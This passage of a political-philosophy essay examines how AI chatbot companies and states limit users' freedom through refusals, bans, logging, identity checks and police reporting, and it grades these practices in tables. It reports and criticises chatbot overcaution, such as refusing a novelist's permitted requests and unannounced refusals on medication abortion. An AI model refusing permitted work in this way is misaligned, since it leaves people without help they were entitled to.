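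The chatbot market is far from this ideal by any of the recent estimates. ChatGPT received 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October 2026, compared with 24.7% for Gemini and 11.7% for Claude, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a much larger share for ChatGPT when sessions in phone apps are also counted. A third estimate, for May, puts ChatGPT at 46.4%, Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3% (EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*).

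Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Even on the May estimate, the three largest companies alone give

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² ≈ 3,026.

The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

But a company can have a large share of a market that customers can easily leave. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* describes a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 49% of American adults used chatbots. The shares of adults who had used each of seven named chatbots add up to 116%, so the average user has apparently tried more than two. If ChatGPT refuses to help the novelist, she can open Gemini within a minute.

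The novelist can protect herself by leaving, but she can't discipline OpenAI unless many others leave for the same reason. Taylor quotes Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers isn't "absolutely dependent" on any one of them. Smith meant this as praise for markets, which had freed tradesmen from feudal lords. With chatbots, though, the company is the one with this independence. ChatGPT has 1.1 billion monthly users, by EMARKETER's figures, so OpenAI can easily do without the novelist, while she has only a handful of good suppliers.

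If OpenAI bans her, she loses her months of chats about the thriller, her saved instructions and the details ChatGPT has stored about her. ChatGPT lets users download their chats, but she may not be able to once she has lost her account. In the EU, data protection law generally entitles her to a portable copy of the data she supplied. Even with a copy, she would have to explain her plot to another chatbot and set up her preferences again, which might take an afternoon. Someone whose AI agent handles her email, invoices and calendar could need weeks. Several of ChatGPT's rivals belong to companies that provide search engines, office software or operating systems. This makes their chatbots easy to start using, but they could become hard to leave if everything else a person uses is connected to them.

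Leaving a company's service also protects users much better against some practices than others. A user who meets a refusal can ask again elsewhere. A user who dislikes a company's logging can stop adding to the record, but her earlier chats remain for as long as the company keeps them. Switching to Claude would hardly have protected the Goldman Sachs analyst from OpenAI's report to the FBI.

### Ten companies with one rule

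Suppose each of ten companies would refuse 70% of a certain kind of question. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse a given question is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a user who tried all ten would get an answer about 97% of the time. If all ten follow the same rule, they refuse the same questions, and she would get an answer only 30% of the time, the same as if there were one company.

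Real companies fall between these extremes. A user who wants help breaking a bad rule can gain a lot by switching from GPT-5.4 to Grok-4. Switching would do little for a user who wants satire that endorses violence against a government, because the models in the Oversight Board's test refused nearly all such requests.

Companies can end up with similar rules without conspiring, because they face many of the same laws and fear the same bad publicity. They can also copy each other, and OpenAI has put its Model Spec in the public domain to encourage others to use it. Competition also works badly for the people companies most want to avoid, because a rival has much less reason to welcome someone whose questions might get it sued than someone who wants rude limericks.

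OpenAI gives the developers who build apps on its models wide latitude, trusting that those who restrict users too much will lose them to competitors. This is plausible for restrictions that developers choose themselves. But no developer can override what OpenAI calls root-level rules, so users who switch between these apps still face the same rules.

The measures of freedom give different results for the ten companies. For questions that all ten refuse, users are no freer on the option-set measure than they would be with one company. For Pettit, only an agent can dominate, and ten companies that arrived at the same rule separately are not together an agent. None of them could remove the option alone, though any of them could make it available. If they had agreed on the rule, they would be much more like a single company. For Taylor, even tacit collusion restores the power that competition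 removes. He mentions hospitals that keep nurses' wages down through what they call "wage standardization".

Ten companies are still better than one for a user who has been banned, because she can open an account with any of the other nine. That would change if the companies shared lists of banned users. Pettit thought that if nineteenth-century employers could together blacklist any worker who displeased them, it was clear why socialists had regarded those workers as wage slaves. AI companies could blacklist users together more easily if they all checked their users' identities. OpenAI and Anthropic already use the same verification company, Persona, though this doesn't mean that Persona shares user information between them.

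### Private government

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that employers govern their workers, since they give orders and punish people who disobey. She calls this government private because employers treat its decisions as none of the workers' business. She writes that replying that workers can quit is like saying that Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

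An AI company governs much less of a user's life than an employer does. OpenAI can't tell the novelist what to wear or when to eat lunch, and she loses no wages if she leaves. Still, Anderson's point about emigration applies to her too. Being able to leave may limit how badly the company can treat her, but it gives her no say in its rules while she stays.

Nineteenth-century American labour republicans complained that a worker could leave any one employer but had to work for somebody. Most people aren't in this position with chatbots. According to The Next Web, 51% of American adults don't use them, and 60% of these non-users say the reason is a lack of interest. But some of the 21% of workers who use AI in their jobs presumably have to use whatever their employer has bought, and can't stop without leaving the job.

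Nien-hê Hsieh has argued that workers therefore need voice, a right to contest decisions without resigning, as well as exit. Taylor accepts this where competition isn't feasible, but he worries that a state strong enough to supervise every workplace could itself dominate people. He would rather help workers leave, for example with grants for moving to another town. In his later book, *Exit Left* (2017), he calls for an activist government that strengthens competition and pays for exit in markets of all kinds. For chatbots, the equivalent might be a law that makes companies transfer a user's chats and settings to a rival at her request. This would help people who already have a better company to go to, but not someone all ten companies refuse, or someone who worries more about her old records than about her next question.

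### The company's freedom to decline

Companies also have a good case for refusing some requests. If a novelist may decline to ghostwrite a stranger's manifesto, it seems that the people who build a chatbot may decline to have it write one. The manifesto would be their product's work even if no employee typed it.

Users also benefit from companies' freedom to restrict their own products. An AI tutor that won't write a pupil's essay, or a chatbot for small children that won't talk about weapons, can exist only if its makers may restrict it. Such products add to people's options as long as less restrictive ones are also available.

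Shops can also turn customers away for almost any reason except those the law forbids, such as race or religion, and few people consider this tyrannical. Companies may also have to pay for the harm their products do. OpenAI lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among the goals behind its rules. It would be unfair to make a company serve everyone and then hold it liable for whatever they did with its help, so this goal is defensible even if it may sound self-serving.

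The law has long required some businesses to serve customers whom an ordinary shopkeeper could turn away. Innkeepers, ferries, railways and later telephone companies had to serve anyone who behaved properly and paid a reasonable price. Those that carry people, goods or messages are known as *common carriers*. All these businesses offered their services to the public at large, and a traveller they turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. A railway could refuse a passenger only for a reason such as fighting or carrying loose dynamite.

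In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI itself wrote that it expected AI to become a foundational technology "analogous to basic internet infrastructure", and gave this as its reason for keeping root-level rules to a minimum. The closer this prediction comes to being true, the harder it will be for OpenAI to claim the freedom of an ordinary shop. It isn't true yet for most people, if half of American adults don't use chatbots. But some people already depend on them. A blind man who lives alone and uses ChatGPT to read his post is much closer to the stranded traveller than the novelist is.

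Still, a telephone company only carries what its customers say, whereas a chatbot writes the answer. Requiring an AI company to answer every lawful question would mean making it write material for its customers, not just deliver theirs. A telephone company is also easier to excuse for what callers plan, because it doesn't help them plan it.

A narrower duty fits better. It could require the company to keep an account open unless it had a good reason to close it, and to treat similar customers alike, while leaving it free to decide what its model writes. OpenAI could then refuse to plan the courthouse bombing, but it couldn't ban the novelist just for asking. The duty might also cover tasks in which the user supplies nearly everything, such as correcting her commas or opening her own files, since these are closer to carrying her material than to writing something new. As a service becomes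 harder to do without, the company's freedom to shut people out weakens much more than its freedom to choose what its model says.

### Which promises bind the company

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their apps within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. In the new text, OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really"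 wants, a concern close to Berlin's.

Published rules make a company's power less arbitrary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that published rules constrain the company because any change has to be explicit. They also let a user tell whether a refusal is a mistake or a policy. If ChatGPT declines to correct her commas, for example, she can cite the Spec in a complaint.

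But OpenAI can change the model without changing the Spec, and GPT-5's unannounced refusals about medication abortion show that users may hear little about such changes. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully match the Spec, and says it treats training that teaches them to depart from it as a serious bug. Outsiders can send comments on the Spec, but staff approve the final version, so on Pettit's account users don't control it. The Spec also covers only how the model behaves. OpenAI notes that monitoring and enforcement are separate parts of the product, so even if the model followed the Spec perfectly, the novelist would learn little from it about who reads her chats or when OpenAI passes them to the police.

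Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue than on rules. A model with good judgment may treat the novelist better than one that follows a rule about bombs. But she can check a refusal more easily against a rule than against a description of good character, which on Lovett's account is a reason to prefer OpenAI's approach. Anthropic can rewrite its constitution just as OpenAI can rewrite the Spec.

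Appeals give users some say, but here too the company is judging its own decisions. When someone appeals a ban, OpenAI reviews the case "to confirm the outcome", wording that seems to assume the ban was right. Meta has given up more power by funding the Oversight Board through a separate trust and agreeing to follow its rulings on particular posts. An AI company could set up a similar board for bans, with a duty to give reasons. The company might later stop cooperating, but it would have to do so in public.

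A company can withdraw all of these arrangements, at least for the future. It has less freedom to lie about them while they last, because consumer protection law generally forbids companies from misleading customers about what they are selling. But courts can do little to enforce a vague promise, and OpenAI's caveats about its models make it harder to show that anyone was misled.

OpenAI can't withdraw the duties that the law imposes on it. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT was now a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The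 search function has about 159 million users in the EU. It is unsettled how far these duties extend to chats that don't search the web, which is how most people use ChatGPT.

An auditor could find out things that users can't, such as how often the software wrongly flags fiction as a threat, if the audit covers that. But none of these duties gives a user the right to have a refusal or ban overturned. They may not reduce refusals either. The risks Vermeulen and Lemoine expect to matter most include those to public security, public health and minors, and the cheapest way for a company to reduce such risks is often to refuse more.

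## When the gatekeeper is a state or acts for one

OpenAI's October limits on details of past mass attacks apply only to its own products. A mother who wants to know how her child's killer got his gun can still ask Gemini or Claude. If every other chatbot company adopted the same limits, or a legislature made them law, she would be less free, even though ChatGPT's refusal would be the same.

### The same rule from a company, an industry and a legislature

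To illustrate what would happen to her options, suppose she has a 0.9 chance of finding the answer with ChatGPT, 0.85 with the next-best chatbot, 0.3 with the 900-page official report and 0.1 by writing to lawyers who worked on the case.

| Who adopts the rule | Best remaining route | Availability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | Another chatbot | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Every chatbot company | The official report | 0.3 | 0.6 |
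| A legislature, for chatbots | The official report | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A legislature, for chatbots and published reports | Writing to lawyers | 0.1 | 0.8 |

On this measure, a law requiring refusal reduces freedom no more than every company refusing by choice, unless the law also removes other substitutes. The law is likely to last longer, though. If ten companies refuse by choice, an eleventh can win customers by answering, which a law would prevent. The mother can leave OpenAI within a minute, but to escape a law she would have to emigrate or find a chatbot that ignores it. If the law also punished users for asking, she would lose combinations of actions too, such as both asking and keeping her money.

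The statute also interferes with her in a way that a company's refusal may not. A company that refuses can say that it is only withholding its own help, but a legislature that forbids a willing company to answer is stopping someone else from helping. In the example of the snowed-in door, the legislature is like a police officer who sends home a neighbour who has arrived with a shovel. Even on the strict causal view, the officer makes me unfree to leave. If every company would have refused anyway, the law prevents nothing for now, though it would stop the first company that changed its mind.

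### Private and public domination

Pettit distinguishes private domination (*dominium*), in which a person or organisation has unchecked power over someone, from public domination (*imperium*), in which the state has that power. Republicans need a state to prevent private domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that without criminal and civil law, citizens would be at the mercy of whoever was stronger at the moment. But a state that can protect people from companies can also come to dominate those people.

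The encyclopedia illustrates public domination with a colony that its imperial rulers mostly leave alone. The colonists win independence, and their own government then passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is non-interference, independence has made them less free, but republican theorists think it has made them freer because the empire could have imposed any law it liked. By the same reasoning, a government that could order chatbots to refuse anything dominates their users even if it never does so, while a parliament that bans one topic after an open debate may not dominate them.

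A statute can therefore leave the mother less dominated than OpenAI's discretion does, but only under fairly demanding conditions. Lovett requires the law to be public, stable and precise enough to constrain the officials who enforce it. Pettit requires that she share control over it equally with other citizens. In practice, legislators must give reasons that people can debate, anyone must be able to object, and an impartial body must hear the objections. Republican theorists disagree about whether that body should be a court with the power to strike laws down. Simpson would doubt that any such arrangement could make her free.

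If a law meets these conditions, many republicans would say that it leaves her freedom untouched. That is hard to accept when she still can't get her answer. On Pettit's early, milder view, an interference can "condition" a person's freedom, by limiting how she can use it, without "compromising" it. This seems closer to the truth, but it means that she has lost something that the measure of domination doesn't include.

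A law that requires refusals stops a company from answering some requests but leaves it free to refuse any others. The mother would then be subject to the state's power as well as OpenAI's. To reduce OpenAI's power over her, a law would have to restrict what the company may refuse, whom it may ban or what it may do with her records.

### China's quotas for refusing and answering

China both requires and restricts chatbot refusals. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires chatbots to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously induce "illegal and unhealthy" content, and to answer all others.

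An annex explains how to test this. Assessors keep one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and they test it on at least 300 from each. To pass, the model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and at most 5% of those from the second. The second bank has to cover subjects such as China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid all political questions.

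The standard sets precise numbers but uses vague categories. The forbidden questions must cover 17 kinds of risk, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image". A user who wants to joke about a badly built dam can't tell from this wording whether the joke is allowed. The annex also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week, and nothing in the standard requires anyone to publish it. On Lovett's account, a secret list that changes every week doesn't constrain anyone on the users' behalf.

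The standard also restricts some substitutes, including models that a provider installs on a user's own phone or computer. The user has to activate such a model through official channels, and the software has to check its answers against keyword libraries and keep safety logs. A user who runs a model at home would therefore avoid logging only if she set it up without such a provider. Providers must also detect illegal input and announce that they will suspend users who repeatedly enter it.

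It is uncertain how strictly the standard is applied in practice. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, and the quotas are in an annex "for reference". But officials can use the standard when they decide whether to register a service, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk. The American researchers who published the translation think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

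Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. The list of drafters includes no organisation representing users. Chinese users can't vote out the party that governs them or challenge its rules before an independent court. On Pettit's account this is public domination, even where the rule makes chatbots answer more questions than their makers would like.

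Refusal rates alone don't show whether a user can avoid refusals by switching chatbots. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more of the requests to criticise restrictive governments than either DeepSeek model did. But the person in Australia who met those refusals could switch to Grok, while a user in Beijing can only switch from one registered chatbot to another that is held to the same state standard.

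### Laws to protect children

Democracies have also begun to require refusals, mostly to protect children. By the end of July 2026, 16 American states had passed chatbot laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a report by a commission of the Virginia legislature. Many of them regulate how a chatbot presents itself more than what it may discuss. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the laws they compared shared rules on telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and not posing as a licensed professional.

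Some laws require refusals. A 2025 California law requires companies to prevent companion chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026)). The federal GUARD Act would go further by banning AI companions for minors and imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with them. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026 (Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)). A lonely 16-year-old who is refused by one company can try another, but if the GUARD Act becomes law, no company that obeys it could offer him an AI companion.

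Canada's Bill C-34, which is before Parliament, would apply to users of all ages. Large chatbot companies would have to take adequate measures against the risk of giving users harmful content. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct them to a crisis service staffed by people. A novelist would be interrupted if the chatbot misclassified a villain's threat as her own. Penalties could reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, or 5% for the most serious offences, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*.

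The bill protects social media users from excessive caution better than it protects chatbot users. The duty to reduce harmful content on social media explicitly doesn't require measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression", but the corresponding duty for chatbots has no such clause. Chatbot companies would have to give users an easy way to flag harmful answers but not needless refusals, though users could complain about a company's measures to a designated contact person. A company that can be fined heavily for answering but not for refusing will probably refuse too much. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes a similar fear about hate speech on social media as "censorship-by-proxy".

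The bill may not be precise enough to satisfy Lovett either. According to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), the government has left dozens of key issues to later regulations, and one member of parliament defended this by claiming settling them all would take 1,500 pages. Users would have some safeguards, though. The new regulator would have to consider freedom of expression and privacy when making rules. Any limit on a right in the Canadian Charter must also be "prescribed by law" and demonstrably justified, according to *Bill C-34* (Department of Justice Canada, 2026). Canadians can't make OpenAI justify its October limits in that way. The bill is still in committee, which will consider amendments in the new year.

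Age checks show how a law can limit companies' power over users while also interfering with users itself. C-34 would require age checks for pornography and, unless the regulator grants an exemption, for social media accounts. Companies could use the personal information they collected only to check ages, and would have to destroy it afterwards. An adult who shows ID under those terms is less exposed than one who relies on a company's own privacy policy. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to infer that most adults are of age from their search and posting history, so these users would avoid an ID check only because the platforms had been keeping records on them.

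Courts have reached different conclusions about such laws. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages, ArcaMax reports, but Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) notes that many state laws on children's online safety have faced First Amendment challenges. These challenges are a form of the contestation that Pettit wants, and users have no equivalent when a company chooses to check ages.

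### Duties to report

American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to look for it. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia wanted a similar duty for threats of violence. C-34 would instead have the regulator publish guidelines on when a company *should* notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The Government of British Columbia (2026) objected that this falls short of the clear national threshold it had asked for.

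A duty to report with penalties attached could go badly wrong. Suppose a company must pay $10 million whenever it fails to report a user who was planning violence, while a needless report costs it $1,000 in staff time. It then saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of planning violence is above

1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 10,000.

In the invented example of 100 million users, about one in 205 of the roughly 10,000 flags was correct. A company facing these costs would therefore do best to forward them all without reviewing them. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor, said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

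A legislature could reduce this danger by penalizing needless reports too, or by protecting companies that make a reasonable judgment in good faith. It could also forbid companies to report anything below a set threshold, so that users would know what could get them reported. If the law only set out what companies must report, they could still report as many other people as they liked.

An Epoch Times opinion piece, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, predicts that the bill's penalties will push companies to monitor chats and disclose more of them to the police. The bill gives some reason to doubt this, because it doesn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content, and its guidelines on notifying the police don't oblige them to do so. But a chatbot can't end a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill unless software checks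 for such messages. Companies would also have to keep whatever records the regulator needs to judge their compliance.

The bill would at least make reporting more visible. Companies would have to describe how they escalate serious risks to the police and disclose how often they do it, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. OpenAI had no such obligation when it gave its single figure of more than 200 referrals in a quarter.

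### Warrants, emergencies and volunteered chats

The police can also ask for a user's chats. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), in force since 1 January, American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of conversations, though a subpoena may be enough for other information, such as account details. OpenAI's Irish company, which serves users in most of Europe, requires a judge's order from the Irish authorities. OpenAI promises to tell users before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which a warning could endanger someone.

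Police don't need a warrant to have OpenAI preserve a user's data. If they make a valid preservation request, OpenAI will keep the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. A user who deletes a chat the day after such a request may think it will be gone within a month, but police have up to six months to persuade a judge to let them see it.

In an emergency, the federal Stored Communications Act allows but doesn't require the providers it covers to disclose messages without a warrant. They must believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that there is no time to wait. The act dates from 1986, and how well it fits chatbots is debatable, but OpenAI's policy is similar. Officials who make an emergency request have to explain why they can't get legal process in time, and OpenAI then decides case by case.

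The police normally need a judge's approval to read a user's chats with OpenAI. The company can already read them, and when it volunteers a report, it passes what it found to people who can arrest the user, without any official having to justify it to a judge first. The warrant requirement, probably the protection a user would think of first, therefore doesn't apply. The user still has some protection, because the police need evidence to make an arrest and prosecutors need more to get a conviction.

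Neither measure of domination clearly assigns this power to one party, because OpenAI can say that it doesn't punish users and the state can say that it didn't go looking for the chats. This separation matters to the user only if one party would stop the other from acting without good reason. Police provide that check when they investigate carefully, but if they arrest someone on the strength of a chat, the company's reviewer has in effect decided who gets arrested.

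### When a constitution reaches a company

Constitutions mostly limit governments. The First Amendment forbids American officials to suppress speech, but it doesn't stop a company from refusing to write a poem. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't bind even a private nonprofit running New York's public-access television channels. The Canadian Charter's protection against unreasonable searches likewise covers intrusions "by the state". The usual reason is that private parties have rights too. If the First Amendment bound OpenAI as it binds a city, OpenAI would struggle to enforce any rule about what its models may write.

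American courts apply constitutional limits to private conduct mainly when the government compels it, takes part in it, or hands over a job that traditionally only the state has done. Running a chatbot isn't such a job. A statute that requires refusals is easier to challenge than a company's own refusals, because the legislature is restricting speech directly. Constitutional limits would also bind a city that ran its own chatbot, though a court might treat the answers as the city's own speech, which the city may choose.

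A company that scans its own servers for its own reasons isn't carrying out a government search, and police can generally look at whatever its staff have already seen. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known images of child abuse, but no employee had opened them. A federal appeals court ruled that the police needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. If the same reasoning applied to chats, a human reviewer who saved the novelist from a false alarm could also weaken her protection from the police, because he would already have read the conversation.

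Stronger legal duties on companies can also give users stronger constitutional protection. If a statute forced companies to search every chat for the police, users could argue that the companies were acting as the state's agents. That argument is harder to make when officials only encourage searches, and the state may receive much the same reports with fewer limits. But encouragement can be enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply. In 1989, the Supreme Court held that it applied to drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to give workers but didn't require, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the tests and their results. The Court still upheld the tests as reasonable.

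Officials can also pressure a company without passing a law. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not use threats to make a private company suppress it. An official would be doing much the same thing by offering to close an investigation into OpenAI if ChatGPT stopped satirising the governor.

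Republican theorists consider this pressure worse than a statute that imposes the same refusal, because a legislature would have to publish and defend its rule, while the official can deny having made one. If the company complies, the two are equally bad on the option-set measure.

Much official pressure is public and lawful. Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University and wants a law that would impose heavy fines and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). A company could reasonably start refusing more requests before anyone votes on such a law. A court probably wouldn't call the proposal coercion, since proposing laws is part of politics.

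Users also have trouble proving that an official caused a refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users whose posts had been restricted sued federal officials who had urged the companies to act against misinformation. The Supreme Court dismissed their claims without deciding whether the officials had gone too far. It reasoned that the companies had also acted on their own judgment and that the plaintiffs hadn't shown the officials were likely to cause them further harm. OpenAI's policy requires governments to put requests to restrict content in writing and give a legal basis, and the company considers the effect on users' human rights before complying. But it only reserves the right to tell users about such a request and doesn't promise to do so. When GPT-5 suddenly began refusing content about medication abortion, outsiders could date the change but couldn't check who had wanted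 it.

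## Comparing the practices on every measure

If a model refuses to write a protest flyer, the user has many other ways to get one, but the reason for the refusal may be unknown outside the company. The rule against explaining how to build a bomb is well known, but almost no other company will help her with that either. Which refusal reduces her freedom more depends on whether the availability of substitutes matters more than the company's unchecked power, and defenders of the different measures disagree about that.

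We can get some way without settling the disagreement by grading each practice on five dimensions:

- *Options lost*: how much the practice lowers the user's chance of doing what she wants, once she has tried the best substitute.
- *Penalties*: how likely she is to suffer a ban, an arrest or some other punishment, and how bad it would be.
- *Deterrence*: how far she avoids lawful acts because of the practice.
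- *Discretion*: how freely the gatekeeper can apply or change the practice without answering to anyone.
- *Exit*: how hard it is to escape the practice by leaving.

Amartya Sen separates the "opportunity aspect" of freedom, which concerns what people can achieve, from its "process aspect", which includes not being interfered with. Côté explains that Sen thinks a full assessment of freedom needs both. The options a user loses belong to the opportunity aspect, and the gatekeeper's discretion is closer to the process aspect.

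The table grades how much each practice reduces the freedom of an innocent adult whom it affects, from 0 (almost no reduction) to 3 (a large one). Each grade compares a company's service with the same service without that one practice. Losing the ability to combine two things, such as asking a question and leaving no record, counts as a small loss of options. Short-term logs are chats that the company erases within 30 days. Long-term logs last for years, and staff can search them by name. The grades are rough, and a reasonable person could move several of them by a point.

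| Practice | Options lost | Penalties | Deterrence | Discretion | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing weapon-making instructions | 2: poor substitutes, though fiction can do without them | 0: a refusal isn't a penalty | 1: some writers avoid the subject | 1: narrow, well-known rule | 3: most companies refuse too |
| Withholding details that are easily found elsewhere | 1: the search takes longer | 0: asking is safe | 0: nothing to fear | 1: one rule for all, but the company wrote it | 0: other chatbots may answer |
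| Refusing political criticism | 1: she can write it herself | 0: asking is safe | 1: criticism may come to seem improper | 3: nobody has explained the pattern | 1: some models rarely refuse |
| Refusing help against an unjust rule | 2: good advice is hard to find | 0: asking is safe | 1: she may take the refusal as advice to obey | 2: the model judges each rule | 2: most models usually decline |
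| Requiring an identity check | 1: anonymity, or access if she lacks the right ID | 1: a ban is easier to attach to her name | 1: she may keep sensitive work off the account | 2: the company needn't explain a rejection | 2: rivals check identity too |
| Short-term logs | 0: full answers, and the record soon goes | 1: someone could use it within the month | 1: slight caution | 1: staff have little to read, and not for long | 1: old chats soon disappear |
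| Long-term logs that staff can search | 1: full answers, but no lasting secrecy | 2: a court may obtain them years later | 2: reason to avoid intimate subjects | 3: staff can look whenever they like | 3: leaving may not erase old chats |
| Reporting on unpublished criteria | 1: she can ask, but not in confidence | 3: rare, but can mean arrest | 2: she can't tell which words are safe | 3: the company decides alone | 3: leaving can't undo a report |

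### Which practices are worse

A cautious rule is to call one practice worse than another only if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one. The eight practices make 28 pairs, and this rule ranks half of them. From worst to mildest, it ranks reporting, long-term logs, identity checks and short-term logs. Withholding details that are easily found elsewhere is milder than every other practice except short-term logs, and the rule can't rank those two. Reporting and long-term logs are worse than refusing political criticism.

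The remaining 14 pairs can't be ranked because each practice is worse than the other on at least one measure. This is a familiar problem in comparing freedom. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* borrows Will Kymlicka's comparison of London with communist Albania. Londoners could vote and practise their religion, but Albanian drivers met very few traffic lights. If we count every time someone is stopped, red lights might easily outnumber lost votes. Hardly anyone concludes that Albania was freer, so most of us must give some freedoms more weight than others.

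Suppose we weight the grades and add them up, as with the four tasks in the worked example. This assumes that a step from 0 to 1 is as large as a step from 2 to 3. Let *o*, *p*, *d*, *c* and *e* be the weights of options, penalties, deterrence, discretion and exit. Reporting scores three points more than refusing weapon-making instructions on penalties, one more on deterrence and two more on discretion. It scores one point less on options and the same on exit. Reporting is therefore worse if

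3p + d + 2c > o.

When penalties, deterrence and discretion have equal weight, the refusal is worse only if options count more than six times as much as each of them. Few people would weight options that heavily, so this pair is easier to rank than it first appears.

Other pairs are much closer. Refusing help against an unjust rule is worse than refusing political criticism if options and exit together matter more than discretion (o + e > c). Carter gives discretion no weight of its own, so he would say refusing help is worse. Someone who cared only about unchecked power would say the opposite. Whether refusing weapon-making instructions is worse than refusing help against an unjust rule depends only on whether exit matters more than discretion.

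If the cautious rule ranks two practices, no set of positive weights can reverse their order, but changing a grade can. Reporting gets a 3 for penalties because an arrest is so serious, but in the invented figures a reviewer wrongly reports only one innocent user in a million. Someone who multiplied the harm by its probability might give reporting a 1, which would make long-term logs worse than reporting. The 3 seems right for a crime novelist, whose risk is far higher than average.

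A weighted total may also count the same harm twice, since people are often deterred because they fear penalties. The weights may also differ from person to person. Carter, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, warns that comparing one person's freedom with another's becomes very hard if overall freedom depends on values.

### If a law required the same practice

The next table shows how the grades would change if an elected legislature, in a country with independent courts, required every chatbot company to adopt the practice. The law would bind companies and wouldn't punish users.

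| Practice | Options lost | Penalties | Deterrence | Discretion | Exit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing weapon-making instructions | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Most companies refuse already |
| Withholding details that are easily found elsewhere | 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 → 3 | Other chatbots must withhold them too |
| Refusing political criticism | 1 → 2 | 0 | 1 → 2 | 3 | 1 → 3 | The ban protects the people who passed it |
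| Refusing help against an unjust rule | 2 → 3 | 0 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 | The state may have made the unjust rule |
| Requiring an identity check | 1 → 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 3 | Users can appeal to a court but can't go elsewhere |
| Short-term logs | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 | 1 → 3 | No company may offer unrecorded chats |
| Long-term logs that staff can search | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 2 | 3 | Police can count on finding records, but courts can limit searches |
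| Reporting on unpublished criteria | 1 → 2 | 3 | 2 → 3 | 3 | 3 | No chatbot can promise confidentiality |

When a law requires these practices, exit becomes as hard as possible in every row. This matters most for withholding details that are easily found elsewhere, which was one of the two mildest practices when a single company did it. Under a legal requirement, it gets the same grades as refusing weapon-making instructions on every measure except deterrence.

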